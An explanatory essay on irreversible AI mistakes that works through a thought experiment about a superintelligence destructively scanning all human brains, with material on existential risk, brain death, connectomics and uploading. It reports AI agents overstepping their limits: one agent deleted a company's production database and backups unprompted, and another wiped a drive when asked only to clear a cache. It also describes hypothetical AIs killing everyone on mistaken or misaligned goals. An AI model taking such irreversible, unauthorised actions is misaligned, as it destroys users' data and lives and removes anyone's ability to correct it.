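# Unrecoverable AI mistakes: destroyed minds, lost lives and the reasoning about existential risk

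## What makes a mistake unrecoverable

A mistake is unrecoverable when nobody can restore what was lost or make up for it with a substitute. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have studied such mistakes in work on species extinction, climate change and nuclear war. The same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence, because an advanced AI could act on a false belief quickly and on a very large scale.

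A thought experiment about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field, illustrates most of the difficulties. The AI is sure that a detailed enough brain scan preserves the person, but the only method that gives enough detail destroys the tissue. To save people from disease and ageing, it scans every human brain on Earth and stores the data. Its belief is wrong, so although the scans are accurate, everyone is dead and no human is left to identify the mistake.

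The argument that such an act deserves special caution has five steps:

1. The act destroys something of great value.
2. The agent may be mistaken about what the act is worth.
3. When an agent makes an ordinary mistake, somebody notices and repairs it, which limits the cost.
4. Nobody can notice and repair this mistake.
5. The act therefore calls for more caution than the probability of a mistake and the immediate harm would suggest on their own.

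The conclusion rests on expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town council closes a road, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the closure is a mistake that reduces residents' welfare by 100 units a year. If the council would notice and reopen the road after one year, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100, or 5 units. If nobody could ever reopen it, the expected loss is 5 units every year, or 200 units over forty years. That is forty times larger, although the probability of error and the first year's harm are the same.

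A critic could reply that this is ordinary arithmetic and that irreversibility adds nothing to it, since anyone who had counted all forty years would have reached the right figure without a special rule. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, concedes much of this. On one reading, it says, irreversibility is only an aspect of how serious a harm is, and it works as an amplifier. The critic is right about the road, where step 5 corrects only an agent who considered just the immediate harm. A more ambitious version of the idea applies when information is missing and may arrive later. Sunstein's earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay something now to keep the ability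 to prevent it later.

Step 2 requires only that a mistake is possible given what the agent knows. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which turned out to be physically impossible. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom still treats the test as a real risk at the time, because people have to decide on their best current estimate, and that estimate left some chance of disaster.

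The AI in the thought experiment is harder to persuade because it is certain it is right. An agent that assigns zero probability to being mistaken will calculate an expected loss of zero, however permanent the loss would be. The five steps apply to an agent that leaves some room for error, and to the people who build an AI and decide what it may do without asking.

### The objection that every act is irreversible

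Strictly speaking, no past state ever returns. Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* also grants that all actions are in some sense irreversible. If so, step 4 would call for special caution about every action, including playing tennis or deciding not to, and so would not single out any of them.

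According to Sunstein, whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. If a government builds a highway in upstate New York in May, nobody can later change what happened on that land that month, so under that narrow description the decision is irreversible by definition. But a later government can tear up the highway. People usually want to restore a condition, such as a standing forest, a working database or a living person, and they don't need to change the past to do that. In the useful sense, an act is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier condition afterward.

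The boundary is still blurred, because some damaged places recover if somebody spends enough money and waits long enough. Sunstein therefore suggests that there may be a continuum of cost rather than a clean break between reversible and irreversible. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 articles that relied substantially on one or both concepts and found that 74.7 per cent gave no explicit definition. The review calls a change irreversible in a relative sense if it will not reverse within a human timescale but might over a longer one, and in a categorical sense if no reversal is possible at all, as with extinction. The word's meaning also varies between disciplines. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. In economics,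 an irreversible investment is simply a sunk cost, like money spent on advertising. Killing everyone is irreversible in the categorical sense, unless the stored scans turn out to be enough to bring people back.

Permanence is also a poor guide to importance. Sunstein observes that the loss of a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody thinks it calls for a precautionary policy. Answering the objection therefore requires both a better definition of "irreversible" and an account of what else is true of the losses that worry people.

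### Three properties, tested on four cases

Three properties tend to travel together under the one word:

- Nobody can restore the earlier state.
- Nothing can substitute for what was lost.
- Those who could have noticed and corrected the error are gone.

An act is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, and many irreversible acts are harmless. A mistake is unrecoverable if it is irreversible and nothing can substitute for what it destroyed. Whether anyone is there to correct the error is a separate matter, which determines whether the mistake can at least serve as a lesson.

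| Case | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Can anything substitute for the loss? | Is anyone left to correct the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deleted file with a backup | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| A deleted file without a backup | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| One person's death | No | No | Yes |
| The death of everyone | No | No | No |

An incident in April 2026 shows how a backup can make a deletion recoverable, and how hard this can be to recognise at the time. PocketOS, a startup that supplies software to rental businesses, was using an AI coding agent. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent erased the company's live database and the associated backups with a single command to Railway, which hosted them. Railway's first messages suggested that it could recover neither, according to Tom's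 Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway then restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster copies off-site, and that the command had made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

The disruption lasted more than thirty hours, and that time can't be recovered, so in that sense the objector is right even here. But the rental businesses got back the records they needed. The deletion took effect at once in April, and Railway has since changed its system so that one sent by the same route can be undone for 48 hours. Whether an act is irreversible therefore depends partly on how the system around it is set up.

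TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes a worse outcome. A developer asked an AI agent to clear a project's cache, a store of temporary files, and the agent wiped an entire drive. If no other copy existed, nobody could restore the contents. Even then, a programmer could rewrite lost code, but nobody could retake a photograph of a grandmother who has died. The developer was still there to notice the loss, though, and posted an account that other users could learn from.

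Nothing can substitute for a person who has died. Sunstein makes a similar point about species. People who call the loss of a species irreversible mean that the species was unique and that other goods cannot take its place, just as an artificial watercourse would not take the place of a wild river. They are saying more than that compensation would be expensive. Sunstein adds that a good without substitutes need not be infinitely valuable. Parents take some precautions to protect their children and decline others, without treating a child as replaceable.

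Other people can still learn from a single death. A hospital, for example, can investigate it and change a procedure. Bostrom points out that humanity's approach to danger grew out of trial and error with hazards of this sort, from poisonous foods and car accidents to epidemics and the Chernobyl disaster. Some of these killed enormous numbers of people, but each left survivors who could do better next time.

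Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. People can recover from or cope with an "endurable" harm, while a "terminal" harm kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. He calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal. An existential catastrophe is therefore human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, though authors differ over the exact wording. It need not result from an error, since an asteroid could cause one. When an error does cause one, people get no second attempt, so Bostrom concludes that they must rely on foresight and make sacrifices to prevent a disaster they have not yet seen.

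In the scanning case, the AI survives and might later work out that scans do not preserve people. That discovery would help only if the damage could be repaired, and the only thing left to repair it with would be the stored data. Whether running a copy would count as repair depends on whether the copy would be the same person. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a similar kind of loss. A loss can be irreparable because nothing will restore the earlier state, or because what can be done is not enough, and sometimes "outsiders can never know if it is" enough.

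### Where the error can lie

The same act, scanning and destroying every brain, could follow from mistakes of quite different kinds.

An AI might be misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with what its developers intended. In Bostrom's example, people ask an AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The AI makes no factual error, but its designers made a mistake by giving it a goal that left out nearly everything they cared about. Such an AI might scan brains because the data were useful for some project, without caring whether anyone survived.

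A false factual belief can be enough to cause an unrecoverable mistake, even when the AI's aims are good. The AI might think that its scans capture every feature of the brain that memory depends on when they miss one. The database deletion involved a smaller error of this kind. According to Abdelwahab, nobody told the agent to delete anything; it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. He adds that agents are often wrong about which systems are live and which are only for testing.

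In the original thought experiment, the AI makes a philosophical error when it believes that a perfect record of a brain is enough for the person to continue. It aims for people to survive, so by definition it is not misaligned in that respect, and its scans may be physically perfect. A more capable AI should make fewer factual errors because it can run better tests, but it is much less clear what test would expose a false belief about personal survival.

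Bostrom briefly discusses philosophical error when he considers humanity choosing to die out. He reasons that this choice would not be a disaster if it really were better not to exist, but that "erroneous collective suicide" would be an existential catastrophe. He thought such an error extremely unlikely. His estimate concerned people who decide for themselves that life is not worth living, a view almost nobody wants to act on. It offers little reassurance about an AI that decides for everyone, based on a theory under which nobody dies.

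A false philosophical belief can also kill by making someone too cautious. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay from the Brain Preservation Foundation, imagines a man who dies because he refuses a medical procedure that temporarily stops all brain activity. He believes that the interruption would end him and that somebody else would wake up. Real patients have undergone the procedure, and there are hundreds of reports of them leading high-functioning lives. The man's refusal was as final as the AI's scan, and it too rested on a mistake about what a person needs to survive. Sunstein makes a similar point about environmental policy, where a precaution against one irreversible loss can cause another.

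## Why a detailed brain scan destroys the brain, and what the scan keeps

Death is final today because a brain without blood soon suffers damage that no doctor can repair. An AI that scanned brains would destroy the tissue too, but it would keep a record of the structure. The value of that record depends on which parts of the structure hold a person's memories and personality, and whether the scan captures them.

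### How a brain dies

Consciousness and measurable electrical activity in the brain disappear within 30 seconds of the heart stopping, according to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*. The neurons, or nerve cells, die much later. Living neurons use energy to keep different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside their membranes. One to five minutes after a severe loss of blood flow, this difference collapses in a wave that crosses the brain's grey matter at 2 to 9 millimetres a minute.

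Pensato, Ospel and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading depolarization*, describe the wave as both the usual way grey matter dies and its last reversible state. If blood returns soon enough, the neurons can recharge and survive. Otherwise they pass a "commitment point", after which they will die even if circulation resumes. How soon they reach it depends mostly on how much blood still gets through. When researchers blocked a brain artery in rats, neurons began to die only after the depolarization had lasted more than 15 minutes. Rats whose blood flow returned within that time had no dead neurons three days later.

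A cold brain survives longer without blood flow, so surgeons chill patients before operations that temporarily stop the circulation and all brain activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) note in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* that these patients routinely recover full neurological function after 30 minutes without a heartbeat. Whatever stores a person's long-term memories can therefore survive a complete pause in brain activity.

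Some brain cells can also work again hours after death. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) pumped an oxygen-carrying fluid through the brains of slaughtered pigs for six hours, starting four hours after death. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* reports that blood vessels responded to drugs, cells used energy again, and a small number of neurons showed synaptic activity when the team tested them separately. No coordinated electrical activity returned across the whole brain, so the experiment did not revive a mind. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes a later version of the method, with delays of 30 to 240 minutes and a working liver added to the circuit. These results indicate that a brain stops working some time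 before its structure is gone.

### What counts as dead

Doctors and lawmakers have changed the definition of death as doctors have learned to reverse more conditions. For most of history, people were considered dead when their heart and breathing had stopped. In the twentieth century, doctors learned to restart some hearts, and ventilators could keep a patient's blood circulating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968, a Harvard committee proposed criteria for death based on the brain. Under the American model statute of 1981, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing, or all functions of the entire brain, have irreversibly stopped.

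The word "irreversibly" is used loosely here. If a patient has refused resuscitation, a doctor may pronounce death while someone could still restart the heart. Merkle objects in *Information-Theoretic Death* that such criteria only summarise the conditions that present treatments fail to reverse, and do not cover what future medicine might do.

In *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle set out a definition of death meant to hold however much medicine improves. Under his information-theoretic criterion, a person is dead only when the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them, even in principle. If those structures are damaged or no longer working, the person is not dead so long as someone could still infer their original state. Merkle compares this to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor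 window. It stops running at once, but the pattern on its disk remains, and a technician could in principle recover everything. Cremation meets the criterion for death because it destroys the brain's structures beyond recovery.

A legal case shows why the definition of death matters. In 1989 Thomas Donaldson, who had brain cancer, asked the California courts to let doctors hasten his death so that they could preserve his brain before the tumour damaged it further. By the ordinary criteria for death, the doctors would have been killing him. Andrade and Campo Redondo argue in *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* that under the information-theoretic criterion the act would not have been euthanasia, and they call it "cryocide" instead.

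Nobody can apply the criterion with confidence without knowing how the brain stores memories. It also rests on assumptions about physics and minds. Merkle accepts that a discovery such as time travel would force him to revise his claim that information-theoretic death is irreversible. He also assumes that a digital file could fully describe a mind, as it can a piece of music, which leaves open whether a person rebuilt from the file would be the same person.

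The AI in the thought experiment could argue that, by Merkle's criterion, nobody has died as long as its stored scans contain enough to infer everyone's memories and personalities. But if the scans miss something essential, everyone died when their brain tissue was destroyed. The AI would have the same files either way, and could no longer check them against the brains.

### Scanning a brain at the level of synapses

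Neurons communicate mostly at synapses, junctions where a gap of about 20 nanometres separates one cell from the next. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. Destructive scanning means recording a brain's structure by a method that destroys the tissue, and Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, outlines one version in which a scientist freezes the brain and analyses it layer by layer. Laboratories that map synapses today usually fix the tissue with chemicals, in roughly these steps:

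1. **Fixation.** A technician pumps an aldehyde such as glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels. It links proteins together and locks the cells in place. In animal work this happens under deep anaesthesia, because decay starts as soon as the blood stops, and it kills the animal.
2. **Staining.** The technician soaks the tissue in heavy metals such as osmium, which bind to cell membranes. Without them an electron microscope would show very little contrast.
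3. **Embedding and slicing.** Resin replaces the water in the tissue and sets hard. A diamond knife then cuts slices about 30 to 40 nanometres thick, thousands of times thinner than a sheet of paper. Some laboratories use an ion beam instead, which burns away each layer after the microscope has imaged it.
4. **Electron microscopy.** The microscope fires electrons at each slice in a vacuum and records an image in which one pixel covers a few nanometres.
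5. **Reconstruction.** Software aligns the images, follows the outline of each cell from slice to slice and marks the synapses. People then correct its mistakes, such as two neurons joined into one or a branch cut off from its cell.

Fixation alone kills the brain, and the later steps remove most of the chemistry that a scientist might want to examine afterwards. In expansion microscopy, a newer technique, researchers swell the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its details. Some newer X-ray methods can image a stained block without slicing it. Both approaches still begin with dead, chemically treated tissue.

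Scanners that work on living people fall far short of this resolution. A typical magnetic resonance image (MRI) divides the brain into cubes about a millimetre wide, and a cube that size in mouse cortex contains around half a billion synapses. Smaller cubes give weaker signals, and the water molecules that produce the signal drift several micrometres during the measurement, many times the width of a synaptic gap. Light microscopes can see individual synapses in a living mouse, but brain tissue scatters light, so they reach only about a millimetre deep. Electrons cannot pass through thick, wet tissue, and X-rays intense enough to resolve synapses throughout a living brain would damage it.

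Chalmers wrote in 2010 that no non-invasive technology with the required detail was on the horizon, though he noted that imaging was improving quickly. He also described a gradual alternative in which tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and replace them one at a time. No known law of physics requires a detailed scan to destroy the brain. A superintelligence might find a gentler method, so it would have good reason to look for one before using the method that kills.

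### How large the maps are

In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the first wiring diagram of a whole adult fruit fly brain. The same year, a team from Harvard and Google published a reconstruction of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, removed during a patient's epilepsy surgery. The MICrONS consortium published a reconstruction of a similar volume of mouse visual cortex in 2025. Later that year, a preprint described a larger fly map, covering about 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male.

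| Reconstruction | Cells | Synapses | Image data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult fruit fly brain (2024) | about 139,000 neurons | about 50 million | about 0.1 petabytes |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ (2024) | about 57,000 cells of all kinds | about 150 million | 1.4 petabytes |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ (2025) | more than 200,000 cells of all kinds | about 520 million | 1.6 petabytes |
| Whole human brain (scaled up) | about 86 billion neurons | about 180 trillion | about 1.7 to 1.9 million petabytes |

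A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The last row assumes a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres:

- Image data, from the human sample: 1.4 petabytes × 1.2 million = 1.68 million petabytes.
- Image data, from the mouse sample: 1.6 petabytes × 1.2 million = 1.92 million petabytes.
- Synapses, from the human sample: 150 million × 1.2 million = 180 trillion.

These are rough figures, and the synapse count is probably too high because much of the brain is white matter, which contains few synapses. Scaling the fly's 0.1 petabytes of data by the number of neurons gives a much lower figure of 62,000 petabytes, since a human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons. That is too low, because human neurons are far larger than a fly's and take up many more images.

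The physical work grows just as fast. Cutting a brain 150 millimetres long into 40-nanometre slices would produce 3.75 million slices, each far wider than any the mouse team handled. Imaging the mouse sample took a little under six months. At half a year per cubic millimetre, the same equipment would need about 600,000 years to image one human brain. Faster machines working in parallel could shorten that enormously, so the estimate applies to present methods and doesn't limit what a superintelligence could do.

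Storing the scan creates a second opportunity for an irreversible mistake. Recording a synapse could take 12 bytes, with 37 bits to identify each of the two neurons it connects and 22 bits to describe its strength. A list of 180 trillion synapses would take up about 2 petabytes, roughly 800,000 times less than the images. An AI storing billions of people would save a lot of space by keeping only the lists. If memory depended on some feature that was visible in the images but absent from the list, deleting the images would destroy the last record of that feature.

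### What the images leave out

An electron microscope shows the shapes of cells and the positions and sizes of their synapses, but much less about which molecules are where. Two synapses that look alike may contain different receptors, the proteins that detect chemical signals, and two neurons of the same shape may have different ion channels and so fire under different conditions. Gap junctions, which pass electrical signals directly between cells, are hard to see at the resolutions that large projects use. The images also don't record the brain's activity.

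Whether these gaps matter depends on how memory works. There is good evidence that long-term memories depend on something stable. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) describes experiments in which scientists stopped animals from making new proteins. This disrupted memory when done around the time of training, but had no effect on recall when done six or more days later. Other scientists have triggered a memory in mice by stimulating a chosen group of neurons, and have erased memories and created artificial ones.

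It is harder to say which stable feature stores memories. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, report that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence is lacking. Many synapses sit on small bumps called dendritic spines. On mature neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, these spines disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places on rewarming. Yet people who undergo deep cooling keep their memories. Something other than the spines may therefore store their locations, and an image taken while the spines were missing would not show them.

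When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in neuronal connections and synaptic strengths. They disagreed about how detailed a scan would have to be, but a majority thought that to read out a memory, it would have to record at least some of the types and locations of individual biomolecules. A standard electron microscope scan mostly does not record these.

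### From a map to a working brain

An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. An upload is a running emulation built from a scan of a person's brain. To build one, a programmer needs the brain's wiring and rules for how each cell responds to its inputs. The rules have to come from somewhere other than the scan images.

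The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. The wiring map shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how the cells respond. Nobody has yet built an emulation that reproduces the full behaviour of a living worm, let alone what an individual worm has learned.

The best published result for a whole brain comes from the fly. In 2024, a team led by Philip Shiu built a model from the fly's wiring, using the same simple firing rule for every neuron. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues say it partly reproduces the fly's natural feeding behaviour, and stress that feeding is an instinct. A model could reproduce it from wiring that all flies share, without containing anything an individual fly had learned.

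In 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a fly brain model to a simulated body, which walked and fed. The result was not peer-reviewed. Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that a brain model is accurate, because engineers have to build the link between the model's output and the body's muscles, and that link can account for some of the skill. A better test would be to train an animal, scan its brain and check whether the emulation retains what the animal learned. As of 2026, no published work has shown this for any animal.

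The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 expected slow progress. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of emulating a worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. For a human, the median respondent put the chance at 10 per cent by 2075 and 90 per cent by 2200.

### Preserving a brain without scanning it

Cryonics organisations store people, or only their brains, after legal death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Several hundred people are in storage worldwide, and nobody has revived any of them. The usual method replaces much of the tissue's water with chemicals that limit ice formation, then cools the tissue to a very low temperature. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, notes that scientists cannot yet reversibly preserve any organ as large as a heart or brain in this way.

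Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation protects the structure of the brain's cells but does not keep them alive. Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described the method in 2015, in work that Merkle quotes. They fixed rabbit and pig brains with glutaraldehyde, then spent several hours adding ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze, until its concentration reached 65 per cent. They could then cool the brains to −135 °C, where the tissue turns into a glass-like solid without forming ice. The preserved brains stay stable indefinitely, and their synapses remain visible. Researchers also expect the proteins, fats and genetic material to stay in place, although the electrical and chemical gradients across the cell membranes are lost.

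A biologist would call both a preserved brain and a scanned one dead, but the preserved brain still exists. If scientists discovered in fifty years that memory depended on a particular protein, they could look for it there. An AI that had sliced the brain and stored only images would be limited to whatever its method had recorded. Some advocates also cite preservation of the dying as a reason to slow AI development.

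Preservation works less well in practice than in the laboratory. The law requires organisations to wait until a doctor declares death, and during that wait clots can form that keep the chemicals from reaching parts of the brain, and cells begin to break down. In the survey of doctors by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.7 per cent would allow a dying patient to receive a blood thinner to reduce the clotting. If an unconscious patient had chosen assisted dying and asked for preservation to begin before the heart stops, 44.3 per cent would make this legal and 28.8 per cent would not.

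### What neuroscientists and doctors think is preserved

The 2025 survey of neuroscientists had 312 respondents. The researchers wrote to people who had published papers on the physical basis of memory and to people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. About 12 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second replied. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it was less likely to attract enthusiasts for brain preservation.

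For the main question, respondents estimated how likely a brain was to "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories" if aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation had worked perfectly. The median answer was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. The median was 30 per cent among specialists in the physical basis of memory and 50 per cent in the conference group, a difference that could be due to chance.

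Respondents to the survey gave a 40 per cent chance that a preserved brain keeps "at least some" of its memories, though summaries often omit that qualification. The survey also asked a more demanding question, whether someone could in theory use the preserved brain to build an emulation that accurately reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40 per cent when respondents assumed only general data on how the species' neurons behave, and 62 per cent when they could assume detailed recordings from that animal's own brain cells. The mouse cortex project gathered some evidence of this kind by recording about 75,000 neurons while the living mouse watched videos. An AI that scanned people without first recording their brain activity would have only the general data, which is the less favourable case.

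Doctors were less hopeful. The 2026 paper reports an October 2025 survey of 334 American physicians, conducted through an online platform that checks their credentials. They imagined an elderly patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with tests showing the brain intact down to its synapses and key biomolecules. They then estimated the probability that "a significant amount" of the information needed for long-term memory and personality remained, so that revival might be technologically possible even in the distant future. The median estimate was 25.5 per cent, and medians for individual specialties ranged from about 20 to 30 per cent. Asked separately about the plausibility of some form of revival, 27.9 per cent called it somewhat or very plausible and 47.0 per cent somewhat or very implausible.

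The paper compares the 25.5 per cent with survival rates for accepted emergency treatments, such as the 22 per cent of patients who reach hospital admission alive after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Doctors have counted the patients who survived resuscitation, whereas nobody has ever observed a revival after preservation, so the survey measures opinion about an untested possibility. The paper acknowledges this difference. The same three researchers ran both surveys, and they are not neutral about the subject. One works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and another has written a book arguing that humanity should abolish death.

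Respondents considered intact, preserved tissue, including molecules that an electron microscope scan would not record, so neither percentage estimates the chance that an AI's stored scans contain everyone's memories. If the missing molecules matter, that chance is lower than the chance for the brains themselves.

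## Whether a copy would undo the loss

Suppose now that the AI's scans record every feature of the brain that memory and personality depend on, and years later someone runs the scan of a woman called Anna on a computer. The upload talks as Anna did, remembers her childhood and asks about her sister. This undoes the loss only if the upload is conscious and is Anna. If it isn't conscious, nobody has come back. If it is conscious but isn't Anna, then Anna is still dead and a new person has her memories.

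The answer may depend on how the upload came about. Chalmers distinguishes several methods:

- Destructive uploading destroys the original brain.
- Nondestructive uploading leaves the brain intact, so the original person and the upload both exist.
- Gradual uploading replaces the brain a little at a time with artificial parts that do the same work.
- Reconstructive uploading rebuilds someone from records, which might include old brain scans, videos, writings and other people's memories.

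The AI in the thought experiment scans destructively and stores the data. Chalmers treats running such a scan later as much the same as destructive uploading with a delay. Nobody has any experiences during the delay, but people who think we survive uploading can compare it to a long coma.

### Whether the upload would be conscious

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* takes this definition from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and adds that consciousness is not primarily about what a system does. Talking with Anna's upload would therefore show how intelligent it was but wouldn't settle whether it felt anything, and nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness directly.

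On biological theories, only living systems can be conscious. On functionalist theories, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer organised in the right way would be conscious too. To argue against the idea that a computer could think, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him notes in Chinese, which he cannot read. He uses the book to look up which characters to write in reply, and his answers convince the Chinese speakers outside that he understands them. Searle understands none of the messages, and he thought the same was true of a computer following a program.

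Supporters of Searle's view like to point out that a simulated volcano doesn't erupt. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but replies that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend on what a thing consists of, and others depend only on its organisation. He argues that consciousness depends on organisation, using a case of gradual uploading:

1. A surgeon replaces one tiny part of Anna's brain with a circuit that responds to every input exactly as the original part did. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so her behaviour doesn't change.
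2. The surgeon continues until no biological part remains.
3. Anna's consciousness must disappear suddenly at some stage, fade over many stages, or remain throughout.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron, or part of one, would switch off a whole conscious mind. That seems extremely unlikely.
5. If it faded, there would be a stage at which Anna saw only in black and white, say, but went on describing colours and sincerely believed that nothing had changed. A conscious person would be badly wrong about her own experience while her mind worked normally.
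6. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that her consciousness would remain.

The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. If it can't, the surgeon could never complete the replacement. A critic who grants this assumption can still accept step 5 and reject step 6, by holding that a person could be this wrong about her own experience. Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant supplies each forgotten name. People with dementia often discover a loss when they fail at something they used to manage. Anna would never fail in this way, so she would have no way to discover that her mind was shrinking.

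Chalmers and Agar agree about how Anna would behave but disagree about how far a mind can be mistaken about itself. Chalmers has the better case if the mistakes he describes are as strange as they sound. But people's sense of what is strange comes from experience with biological brains, and nobody knows whether it is reliable for anything else. Chalmers says that nobody has even the beginnings of an orthodox theory of why brains are conscious.

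### Whether the upload would be Anna

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit distinguishes qualitative identity, or exact similarity, from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be qualitatively identical and still be two balls. Someone who fears death wants to know about numerical identity. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself. The twin would have the same kind of conscious experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Two beings can therefore have the same organisation without being the same person.

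His argument against surviving a destructive scan starts with a scan that does no harm. Suppose a scanner records Anna's brain without hurting her, and her upload starts running. Most people would say that the woman who was scanned is still Anna, that she keeps her house, job and marriage, and that the upload is someone else. It is hard to see how killing her would then turn the upload into Anna. If it couldn't, destructive uploading kills the original person and leaves a copy.

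One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being continues her most closely. While the woman in the coat exists, she is the closest continuation, and if she dies, the upload takes her place. The drawback is that whether the upload is Anna then depends on what has happened to somebody else. Another reply treats the scan as a kind of splitting, in which Anna survives as both the woman and the upload. Two beings can't both be numerically identical to one, so this reply requires a sense of survival that doesn't involve identity. Chalmers thinks it is the best reply open to an optimist, though it doesn't settle which of the two owns Anna's house.

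An argument from gradual replacement supports the opposite view. Suppose a surgeon replaces 1 per cent of Anna's brain every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills her, and if each operation leaves her the same person, she is the same person at the end. The surgeon could then do the work over hours, minutes or seconds, and no particular speed seems to separate survival from death. Instant replacement is the limit of this process, so perhaps she would survive that too.

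A pessimist who rejects instant uploading can answer that the stages in between matter. People normally call a ship the same ship after shipwrights replace its planks one by one, but they call a duplicate built from new timber in another yard a new ship. A destructive scan is like building the duplicate, because no partly replaced brain ever connects the old one to the new. Chalmers accepts that this is the pessimist's best reply. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading and leans towards thinking that they would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate before having one.

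Philosophers also disagree. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that included a question about a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent that the traveller dies. The survey didn't cover uploading, which replaces the biological brain as well as the matter, so believing that a person survives it requires at least as much optimism. The AI in the thought experiment would have acted on a belief that many philosophers rejected.

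### If people are animals

The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, thinks that no scan, however good, could move a person into a computer. People appear to be animals, or at least material things such as brains. A material thing can replace all its matter gradually, as the human body does, but not all at once. If someone telegraphs a complete description of a shoe, a cobbler can make another from it, but the original shoe stays where it was. Olson thinks that scanning a person, likewise, may leave the animal unharmed, injure it or destroy it, but never turns it into information. If he is right, Anna died when the AI scanned her, and her loss is unrecoverable however many conscious uploads anyone runs.

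In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like the text of a novel, which can exist in many printed copies. Some enthusiasts hold a similar view, that a person is a pattern. Olson objects that patterns don't change or do anything. If someone moves chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs have a new pattern, but the square pattern hasn't become circular. People do change, for example when they wake up, so a person is at most a thing that has a pattern.

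Olson also describes two societies that own the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The British society has decades of questions for him but thinks he has suffered enough, so it wants to create a replica and leave the man himself in peace. The Austrian society wants to bring back the real Wittgenstein to attract tourists. If uploading moves people into computers, both projects should be possible, yet the two societies would have to do exactly the same thing. Olson thinks this removes the difference between a person and a copy.

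His case is weaker against gradual uploading. He admits that puzzles about copies are much harder to construct when a surgeon replaces a brain piece by piece, and his own rule forbids replacing all the matter only when it happens at once. He doubts that anyone would accept gradual uploading but reject instant uploading, but the comparison with the ship gives a reason to do so.

### If identity is not what matters

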